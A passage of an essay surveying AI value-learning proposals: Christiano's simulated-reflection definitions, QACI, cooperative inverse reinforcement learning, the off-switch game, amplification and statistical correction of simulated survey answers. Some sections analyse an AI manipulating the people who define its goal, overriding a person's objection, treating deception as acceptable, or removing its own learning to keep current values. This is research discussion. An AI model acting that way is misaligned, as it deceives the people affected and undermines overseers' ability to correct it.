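Christiano replied that the simulated person would have unlimited computing power, not an empty box, and could create good surroundings and good company. This deals with the boredom but gives her a very difficult job. Another commenter pointed out that she would have to create other people, organise a productive society and stop everyone's values from drifting, including her own, before she had anyone to help her. She might also create an attractive companion, go on to more intense pleasures, and put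 off the question forever.

Reflecting for longer may itself be risky. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that her values change for the worse and never recover. She then has a 37% chance of avoiding this for 100 years, but only a 5% chance of avoiding it for 300. She could reduce the risk by saving copies of herself from the first day and asking them to approve each major change. But those copies would not understand some of what she had learned since, and might reject real progress as corruption.

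Her circumstances could also change her values directly. Christiano conceded that she might change her mind about how much people in hypothetical situations matter once she learned she was in one. She might also refuse on moral grounds to simulate an Earth with all its suffering, and so lose one source of colleagues.

If a typing error started a program that never finished, she would never output a number. Christiano suggested stopping any program that ran for more than, say, a million years, so that she could experiment safely at first. But he wanted her to eventually be able to run programs of any length, which no time limit allows.

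These objections show that a detailed copy of a sane person is not enough to ensure that long reflection goes well. They don't establish that long reflection is bad for people, since nobody has tried it in these conditions. Developers could compare a simulated person's first days with a real volunteer's, but they would have no such comparison after centuries of simulated reflection.

### Whether different people would agree

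Under the proposal, someone must first choose one person to simulate. One commenter asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person is intelligent enough, since a village fool would presumably fail. Another asked what would happen if the system simulated Hitler.

One person's views can settle without matching anyone else's, even if, as a defender can propose, reflection continues until they have more or less settled. The defender can say that this rule requires no theory of what the answer will be. Suppose one woman starts out strongly attached to liberty and another equally attached to equality. After 500 years of reflection, each may have a consistent philosophy, free of factual errors, and the two may still disagree about which of two societies is better. The AI system would then act on the values of whichever woman the developers had scanned.

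Some people may not want to reflect. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* suggests that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, especially on how they compete for status. Some of these competitions make people want to protect their views from further change. If H were such a person, she could use her unlimited computer to make sure she never changed her mind.

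She might also turn out to be selfish. One participant in the 2012 discussion pointed out that if reflection made the simulated people egoists, they would tell the system to value them instead of the biological humans outside. Even the original woman and her copy could have conflicting interests, because each means a different person by "what is good for me."

The same commenter on the talk nevertheless liked Christiano's design because it assumes less about the nature of morality than rival designs do. H has centuries to find moral facts if they exist, or to work out what she cares about if they don't. This is an advantage over asking developers to settle first whether moral facts exist. H's conclusions would be more convincing if several people who began with very different views reached similar ones. The proposal could include such a group, though someone would still have to choose its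 members and decide what to do if they disagreed.

### Whether the system could influence the answer

An AI system optimizing for a high number would benefit if H chose an easily satisfied goal. It cannot send her a message, because the definition fixes everything she sees. But if the simulated people study the system and react to what they expect it to do, its behaviour can affect their decision. One commenter thought this might be a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

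Another replied that the simulated people should not listen to the system. They are inside the box and must keep the AI out, which reverses the usual worry that an AI will persuade people to let it out. They could write the final goal before running any copy of the system, and let the AI in only when they understood how to do so safely.

This reply works for as long as the simulated people can keep to it. But Christiano wanted them to watch the system's reasoning when deciding what number to output, which gives the system a way to influence them. Their safety then depends on whether they understand the system better than it understands them. They have the advantage of far more time and computing power, but they also have human weaknesses that a clever system could find.

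Threats could come from other agents too. A participant in *An argument against indirect normativity* accepts that a distant agent could use blackmail to take control of an AI system whose designers had not prepared it for this. He adds that many designs face this danger, whether or not they define their goals indirectly. So it is a poor reason to prefer another approach, but Christiano's proposal still needs an answer to it. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano is not convinced that people must work out the theory of rational choice themselves instead of leaving it to an AI system. But a system open to blackmail would need protection while it worked the theory out.

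### Reasoning about an answer nobody can compute

The most direct threat to the proposal is that the system might learn nothing useful about U. Christiano's argument assumes that the system can follow whatever reasoning people can. A commenter tested this assumption by replacing the brain recording in the definition with a cryptographic hash of it, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The definition would then begin by trying every possible recording until one matched the code. This would give the same U, and people who knew where the code came from could still say that U opposes torture. But a system that could not break the code could not learn this from the definition alone.

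Christiano replied that the system would not have to rely on the definition alone. It could notice that humans predict one another well, and borrow their methods or ask them. The commenter wondered what the system would ask, and how people could answer without knowing how to define "torture" mathematically.

This last point looks weaker than it did in 2012. Today's language models learn from human text before anyone gives them a goal, and they can already predict, without a mathematical definition of torture, that people condemn it. Developers could also tell a system whose brain the code came from. But the system would still have to treat what people say about U as evidence about a mathematical quantity. It would also have to predict what H would think about unfamiliar choices, which is harder than predicting that she would oppose torture. Language models are least reliable on those choices,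 and H's centuries of reflection were supposed to help most with them.

### The 2021 version

Christiano later turned to people who are more like real ones. In one of his proposals, which *Superintelligence 21* describes, an AI system called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. This imagined Hugh has more time than the real one, but not centuries or an unlimited computer. However, Arthur does only what Hugh can recognise as good. In chess, it would play the moves Hugh thought were best, even if it could find better ones. *Implementing our considered judgment* sets out a related plan, in which a powerful prediction algorithm approximates the right answer to what a machine should do. A very good answer would be enough, because the resulting machine could then help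 to design a better one.

The 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge includes a new definition of utility that relies on people living in the real world, protected by their AI system. A woman today may have no idea what humanity should do with another galaxy, but she may trust herself to judge better after another day of safe and ordinary life. The next day, she can trust herself one day further ahead, and so on. A long chain of these steps could lead to someone much wiser, though at each step she only has to trust the person she will be a day later.

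Christiano made the change mainly because he worried that a system capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about the 2012 definition. The new definition depends on fairly easy predictions about people, and on predictions about the future that any power-seeking system would have to make anyway. A lesser concern was that the hypothetical people in the 2012 definition were very unlike real people, and might reach bad conclusions or simply different ones. Ideally, people in the new version would not be able to tell that they were helping to define a goal, because they might then reason that their world was only hypothetical and behave differently.

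Critics questioned both improvements. A chain of people might lead into a future that the system considered very unlikely, and the system could gain power without being able to predict anyone there. Christiano proposed using only people very similar to those who will actually exist. Critics also asked why a person at the end of the chain, busy with her own life, would give an opinion about decisions made long before. Copying her into a virtual room and explaining the situation would bring back the problem of people who know they are hypothetical.

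Christiano preferred to ask each person only what she wants for her own future. If the system finds that it cannot provide this, for example because it gathered too few resources years earlier, it reasons backwards and chooses a different action today. The people in the failed future never have to judge their own past.

Christiano doubted that the strict form of this could work. Suppose the system carelessly allows a war, and a woman who flees it meets her husband in a refugee camp. Years later, she understands that the system should have prevented the war. But if she says so, it will choose a future without the war, and therefore without her marriage or her children, so she has a strong reason to say she is satisfied. Christiano did not know how to handle this, although he thought many other definitions of human values had worse versions of the problem that were harder to see because the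 definitions were vague.

The definition also assumes that the system answers questions about these futures honestly, and the rest of the 2021 report tries to find a way to ensure that it does. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, has since focused on how the systems themselves behave. One of its researchers describes a plan to detect structure as it forms in a model during training, then use that structure to estimate how the model will behave. If this works, it may help developers find out whether a system is safe to question, but they will still have to choose whose considered judgement the system should follow.

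### Shorter periods of reflection

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, keeps the mathematical style of the 2012 proposal but requires a person to reflect only briefly. The person receives a computer file containing a question, works on it for perhaps a week and saves an answer in a second file. The AI system's goal depends on what the second file would have contained if the first had held a different question. The answer can include a new question for another such week, so many short periods can add up to a long investigation.

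This reduces the danger that she will lose her mind or her values in isolation. It also means the definition has to pick out a file, which is easier than picking out a mind. But the definition still has to find that file within a mathematical description of the world, and if that description contains a manipulative agent, the answer could be false here too. She may also guess that she is hypothetical as soon as she opens a file containing a very strange question.

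Some moral changes, such as coming to terms with a parent's death, may take one person several years. If simulated people each have only a week before passing their work on, their written notes may also fail to carry over such changes. But a week is short enough that developers could test the system's predictions by giving real volunteers the same questions and comparing their answers a week later.

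## Starting from rough knowledge and correcting it with real answers

Several proposals start with an imperfect picture of what people value and improve it with real feedback. They reject the need for a complete starting point, which each form of the circle seems to require. The order problem requires an account of human values, the checking problem a verified simulator, and the interpretation problem a correct theory of human error. For this to work, the initial picture must be good enough to prevent a disaster while it is still partly wrong, and the feedback must remove errors faster than the process adds new ones.

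### What a model knows before it has a goal

Hibbard thought that a weak system could not learn human values accurately, so any system that could would already be dangerous. Language models weaken this argument. At first, developers train them only to predict text. To predict how a judge will rule or what a character in a novel will resent, a model needs some grasp of what people care about, so it learns a good deal about values before anyone gives it a task.

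*New year, new research agenda post*, an essay on value learning, estimates that learning human values is a small fraction as hard as learning about the whole world. A system could do most of this learning from the data it uses for everything else. According to the essay, researchers still need a precise statement of what the system should learn.

Some defenders of this approach think even that gap is small. Nobody can define sarcasm exactly, but a model trained on a vast amount of text can learn to recognise it from a few examples. Values might work the same way. Sceptics reply that people can check whether a model has recognised sarcasm, or whether a robot has broken a dish, but cannot check whether a label correctly describes what somebody values. The defenders are probably right about ordinary cases, such as the wish to avoid needless pain, but the sceptics are right about cases like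 the smoker's, where the correct label is itself in dispute.

A system may know what people value and still not act on it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, points out that people understand why natural selection made sex pleasurable, but do not conclude that contraception is wrong. A confidence trickster likewise understands his victims' hopes very well but does not try to fulfil them. Knowledge gained from text therefore solves only part of the order problem, but it makes the rest easier because developers can try to connect a system's behaviour to knowledge it already has. Constitutional AI does this by relying on a model's existing understanding of harm to apply a short list of principles.

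The knowledge is also limited to what people say and do. According to the essay, a model might eventually reproduce the process by which people write about values, which would be something like learning the values themselves, but it would probably still make irreversible changes on weak evidence and ignore human irrationality. It might also reject the steps that lead to a cure for cancer, because the people it imitates would not know to endorse them.

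### A system that gains by learning

If the system starts with an imperfect picture of a person's values, it needs a reason to keep improving it. An assistance game provides that reason by making the robot's reward depend on something only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined this idea. In this game, a robot that sees a person wants coffee every morning learns to bring her coffee, not to want some itself.

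The person benefits from teaching the robot. In one of the paper's examples, the two make paperclips and staples. She goes first and makes two items in total, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple at 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she thinks only about her own turn, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that started by treating every θ as equally likely would conclude that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00 on her own turn, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own turn and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

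The robot would have learned less if it had only watched her work efficiently. This is a good reason to tell people when a system is learning from them, and to doubt that recordings of their ordinary behaviour are the best evidence. Teaching the robot also requires her to have some idea of how it will interpret what she does.

### When asking beats acting

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues use the same idea to explain when a robot should let a person stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

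Suppose the owner's rug has a stain that will not come out, and the robot is deciding whether to replace it with an identical new one. Replacing the rug is worth 1 to her if she cares only about having a clean rug, and −1 if she treasures the old one because a friend gave it to her. Keeping the old rug is worth 0. The robot estimates a 60% chance that she wants a new rug.

If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1), or 0.2. If it asks first and she answers correctly, she gets the new rug when she wants it and otherwise keeps the old one, so the expected value is 0.6. Asking is better as long as the interruption reduces that value by less than 0.4.

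The advantage depends on how reliable she is in the robot's model of her. The table uses the standard choice model, where a lower β means more mistakes.

| How the robot models her answer | Chance she answers correctly | Expected value if the robot is 60% sure | Expected value if the robot is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never errs | 100% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| β = 2 | 88% | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| β = 0.5 | 62% | 0.22 | 0.57 |
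| β = 0, a random answer | 50% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| The robot does not ask | – | 0.20 | 0.90 |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot should ask the person only if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 60% sure, it does better by asking unless it thinks her answers are close to random, but if it is 95% sure, it should ask only if it thinks she errs less than 5% of the time.

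A robot is sometimes right to override a person's objection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But a robot with a wrong model of an adult would apply the same reasoning to her. If it mistook her attachment to old belongings for a bias, it would put her objection to replacing an old rug down to that bias and replace the rug anyway.

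A robot can also go wrong by trusting the human it learns from too much. The essay on value learning warns that a system that assumes people cannot be manipulated will treat deceiving them as acceptable, because it will take their high ratings as proof that they enjoy it.

The essay also argues that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can learn an irrational person's values only if somebody has specified how she is irrational and which events count as her actions. Otherwise, the system learns the values of whatever process fits the description. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games, which also works without assuming that the person is rational. The robot still needs some account of how she chooses, and developers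 can't use the method to determine which account is true.

The robot also has less reason to ask as it becomes more certain. This does little harm if it is right, although the owner may still know facts that it doesn't. But a robot that is certain of something false has just as little reason to ask. A system that counted simulated answers as real ones could become certain of something false without ever hearing from its owner.

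### Asking where the candidates disagree

A system that asks questions still has to find the right ones. Soares discusses a well-known story about a program trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did well on photographs held back from training but badly on new ones. The original photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the program had learned to measure brightness.

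At least two rules fitted the training photographs, and the programmers could have distinguished between the rules with one picture of a tank in sunshine. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* observes that a human in the program's place might ask which category the programmers meant, or make new pictures to show the difference.

Soares proposes that value learners do the same. Suppose the training examples give high ratings to happy people and low ratings to people who are suffering. The system might learn to value happiness, or it might learn to value anything human-shaped that claims to be happy, including mechanical dolls. Both rules fit every example because none of the examples includes a doll. The system should detect that its examples don't show which rule is intended, and ask before it builds anything.

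A system can quickly narrow down what someone values by asking questions that divide the remaining possibilities evenly. If it starts with 1,000 equally likely possibilities, ten such questions, answered truthfully, leave about one. A question for which 99% of the possibilities imply the same answer provides, on average, only about a twelfth as much information.

However, the candidates may differ in endless ways that do not matter. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns for a week, then about altitude for another week, and asks whether happy people need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. The system may not find it obvious which question to ask first, even though people do.

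A simulated human could help rank the questions, because extensive reading about people is enough to guess that they care more about brains than breezes. Soares suggests that a system with a sufficiently detailed model of people may already contain the information it needs to do this. Using a simulator to rank questions is much safer than using it to answer them. If it ranks a trivial question too high, a real person wastes a minute. Ranking an important question too low is worse, because nobody gets asked it, so developers would also need to ask some questions that the simulator ranks low.

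The method cannot reveal an error that all the candidates share. If none of them includes the possibility that the dolls are empty inside, they will not disagree about the dolls. The method also tends to select questions that people answer badly, because the candidates will disagree mostly about strange choices, such as what to do with another galaxy, where a real person's reply may be a confident guess. A system should give such replies less weight, but to do so it needs a model of when people are reliable.

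It also wouldn't settle what the smoker values. The candidates differ on whether to order cigarettes, so the system would correctly identify this as an important question, but they all predict that she would give the same answer.

### Whether a nearly right learner corrects itself

Some researchers think a system that starts with values close enough to the right ones will correct its remaining errors. They say full alignment has a "basin of attraction", like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts.

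The claim is most plausible for a system designed as a value learner. Such a system begins with the belief that it should do what people value and that it does not yet fully know what this is. Each piece of evidence then improves its picture. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* makes a stronger claim, that any sufficiently capable AI with nearly the right goals would work out for itself that it ought to become a value learner. The post gives three conditions:

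- The system must be willing to change its goals, and must not use its current goals to judge the change, because they will always reject it.
- It must care what people want, so that the changes move towards human values.
- Repeated changes must make progress overall and never take it outside the basin.

The second condition means the order problem is smaller but not solved. The system needs only enough of the right values to want the rest. That is much less than a complete account, although nobody has measured how much is enough.

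The post's argument for the stronger claim depends on the word "purpose". The post argues that living things get their purpose from evolution and things people build get theirs from their makers, so an AI should conclude that its purpose is whatever its makers intended. Soares's example of contraception is a problem for this argument. People can accept that evolution shaped them to have children without feeling obliged to have them, and an AI could likewise accept that its makers built it for a purpose without feeling obliged to pursue it. The post also admits that a model trained on human text may think of itself as a human with interests of its own. The argument might persuade a system that already cares about its makers' intentions, but it gives no reason to expect other systems to start caring about them.

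A more basic objection is that feedback corrects the system's beliefs about values but not the method by which it forms them. Suppose each round of correction removes 30% of the system's current error, but a flaw in the method adds 0.03. Then

next error = 0.7 × current error + 0.03

If a system's error starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.38 after one round and 0.11 after ten. It never falls below 0.1, because at that level each round adds as much error as it removes. From outside, this would look like convergence, since the error shrinks and then settles. Reducing it further would require a better method.

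A system might assume that a person values whatever she approves after hearing an explanation. Real answers would then teach it to explain things more persuasively, and it would take each new approval as confirmation that it was on the right track. A system that weighs each hypothesis against the evidence will reach the truth if the hypotheses predict different evidence and its starting assumptions aren't hopeless. But Mindermann and Armstrong's rival explanations of a person's behaviour predict the same evidence.

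The essay on value learning proposes also correcting the method, by asking people how they want to be interpreted. For example, a system may accurately predict that a smoker wants cigarettes, while the smoker wants it to treat that desire as an addiction and not as something he truly values. The system would adjust its rules of interpretation to respect this, then apply the new rules and look again for wishes about how to be interpreted.

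This is the most promising reply to the objection, because it lets people's own standards replace the designers' assumptions. It still needs starting rules for deciding which statements express a sincere wish about interpretation, since a contented smoker might make the same request. According to the essay, much of its plan depends on steps nobody knows how to carry out, including choosing these rules.

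Soares adds two ways a system could leave the basin. It might predict that further training would lower its rating of an outcome it now rates highly, and remove the part of itself that learns. Or its model of the world might change so much that its earlier training no longer applies. In his example, a system is trained to make diamond, which it recognises by the arrangement of carbon atoms. If it later describes the world in terms of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find nothing it recognises as a carbon atom, and lose its goal. Words such as "person" and "harm" could fail in the same way when a system encounters emulations or minds that share memories.

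### Amplification

Christiano has proposed a scheme of this kind, called amplification. Developers first train a model to imitate the answers a person gives after, say, ten minutes of thought. The person then takes harder questions, divides each into ten parts and gives each part to a separate copy of the model. The developers train a second model to imitate the answers she gives with this help, and she uses copies of the second model in the next round.

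Answers from the first round reflect about 110 minutes of thought, ten minutes of her own and ten from each of the ten copies. Answers from the second round reflect about 18.5 hours and those from the third about 185 hours, although she never works on any question for longer than ten minutes. The scheme therefore offers some of the benefits of long reflection without leaving a simulated person alone for centuries. A living person takes part in every round and can object to what she sees.

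She can object only to errors she can notice. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time and she needs all ten parts to be right, the first round is wrong about 10% of the time. If the next model imitates those answers faithfully, the second round is wrong about 63% of the time. She could give each part to three copies and take the majority answer. This would reduce the first round's error rate to 0.3% if the copies made unrelated mistakes, but copies of one model will often make the same mistake.

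Some questions may also be impossible to divide into parts. A person deciding whether to forgive her brother might learn little from ten short reports on parts of the question. Amplification suits questions where she can recognise good reasoning when she sees it. It assumes that her judgement of these small steps is sound, and it extends the values she brings to the process without testing them.

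### Correcting a simulated average

For one limited task, statisticians can say exactly how much a few real answers improve many simulated ones. Without any correction, Tan and Zrnic's intervals contained the true average in only 3% of tasks. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a method that keeps the simulated answers but uses real ones to remove their bias:

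corrected average = simulated average + average of (real answer − simulated answer)

The company with the question about care robots and skipped medication simulates 10,000 residents of the town, and 70% say yes. It also asks 100 other residents, chosen at random, and simulates each of them. Of these 100 residents, 53 say yes, but 68 of their simulations do. The simulator is therefore 15 points too high, so the company corrects its estimate from 70% to 55%.

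The correction works even if the simulator is badly biased, because the real answers measure the bias. Whether it also makes the estimate more precise depends on how closely each simulation follows its own person:

standard error = √(variance of the gaps / n + variance of simulated answers / N)

Here n is the number of real people and N is the number of simulated people. A gap is one person's real answer minus their simulated answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

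Suppose half of the real people and half of the simulated people say yes. The 100 real answers alone have a standard error of √(0.25 / 100), or 0.050. If 9% of people disagree with their simulations, equally often in each direction, the variance of the gaps is 0.09. Using the real answers to correct the simulated average lowers the standard error to √(0.09 / 100 + 0.25 / 10,000), or about 0.030. Without the simulator, the company would have needed about 270 real people to do as well.

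If 36% disagree, the standard error rises to about 0.060, so the company would have done better to ignore the simulator. Its answers still have no average bias, but the wrong ones add more noise than the correct ones remove. The break-even point in this example is just under 25% disagreement.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the simulated answers by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 removes the simulated answers. The company estimates the best weight from its real answers.

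| Disagreement | Weight on the simulator | Standard error | Worth this many real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers only | 0 | 0.050 | 100 |
| 9% | 1 | 0.030 | 270 |
| 9% | 0.81 (best) | 0.029 | 299 |
| 36% | 1 | 0.060 | 69 |
| 36% | 0.28 (best) | 0.048 | 108 |

These gains are consistent with the rule that computed answers add no information to the data behind them, because the simulator also draws on other people's text and on facts about 10,000 more residents, such as their ages and jobs.

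*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for using this method. The people who answer must come from the same population as the people the company only simulates, and the company must have the facts the simulator needs about everyone in both groups. The company must also not have trained the simulator on the 100 answers used for the correction, because the simulator would then match those answers unusually well and the company would underestimate the simulator's errors. If residents who distrust AI refuse to answer questions about a care robot, the result will be biased, but so will an ordinary survey with the same refusals.

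### What the correction has gained in real surveys

The gains with today's simulators are much smaller than in the 9% example. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of simulating answers to three questions, on diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Without correction, the simulations missed the true averages by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. With 100 real answers and the best weight, the average error fell to between 3% and 5%.

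Most of this accuracy came from the real answers. On average, adding the simulations made 100 real answers worth as much as 101 to 107 real answers alone, and 114 in the best case. With the weight fixed at 1, the same 100 answers were worth 57 to 68. The models were fairly small, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, so stronger models may do better. Krsteski and colleagues also found that a researcher with few real answers should use most of them to correct the simulator rather than to train it.

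A larger test in Wei and Zhu (2026), *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, supports the same conclusion. It covered 83 questions about Americans' opinions and health, with census data on many more people. For estimating averages, adding predictions from conventional statistical models trained on survey data helped as much as surveying about 7% to 12% more people. Language models also helped, but less. The gains were generally larger for health than for opinions, which is discouraging for value learning.

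Wei and Zhu explain why the gains are modest. If a simulator accounts for a share R² of the variation in people's answers, then

effective number of people ≈ real people / (1 − R²)

An R² of 0.1 therefore adds 11%, and an R² of 0.4 would add 67%. For comparison, 160 teams in a competition used thousands of facts about children's earlier lives to predict outcomes at age 15. The best R² for any outcome was about 0.23, which would add 30%. Better models may raise these figures, but people may differ in ways that no existing record predicts.

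Researchers can get more from a fixed budget by asking more people the questions that the simulator handles badly. In the yes/no example, a company surveying 200 people should ask about 75 of them the question with 9% disagreement and 125 the one with 36%. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) points out, however, that the company has to divide its budget before it has any real answers to the new questions. The company might expect a language model to predict answers about the price of an oat-milk latte better than answers about a ban on gas stoves, but it would not know how much better. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) finds no universal threshold for how many real answers are enough.

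This method addresses the checking problem because it still needs real answers to every question, only fewer of them. But it corrects simulated answers towards what people say, so if 53 of 100 residents say yes because they misread the question, the corrected average will include their mistake.

It also corrects an average but leaves the simulated people unchanged. Adding 15 points of "no" to the total does not reveal which residents the simulator got wrong, and its answers for a small religious minority might have been wrong in the opposite direction. The company would have to survey enough members of that minority to correct their average separately. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared complete sets of answers on two American surveys and found that all six language models they tested left some real people with no close simulated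 counterpart. In their main tests, the models did worse than a method that drew each answer separately from the real totals, ignoring any connection between a person's views on different subjects.
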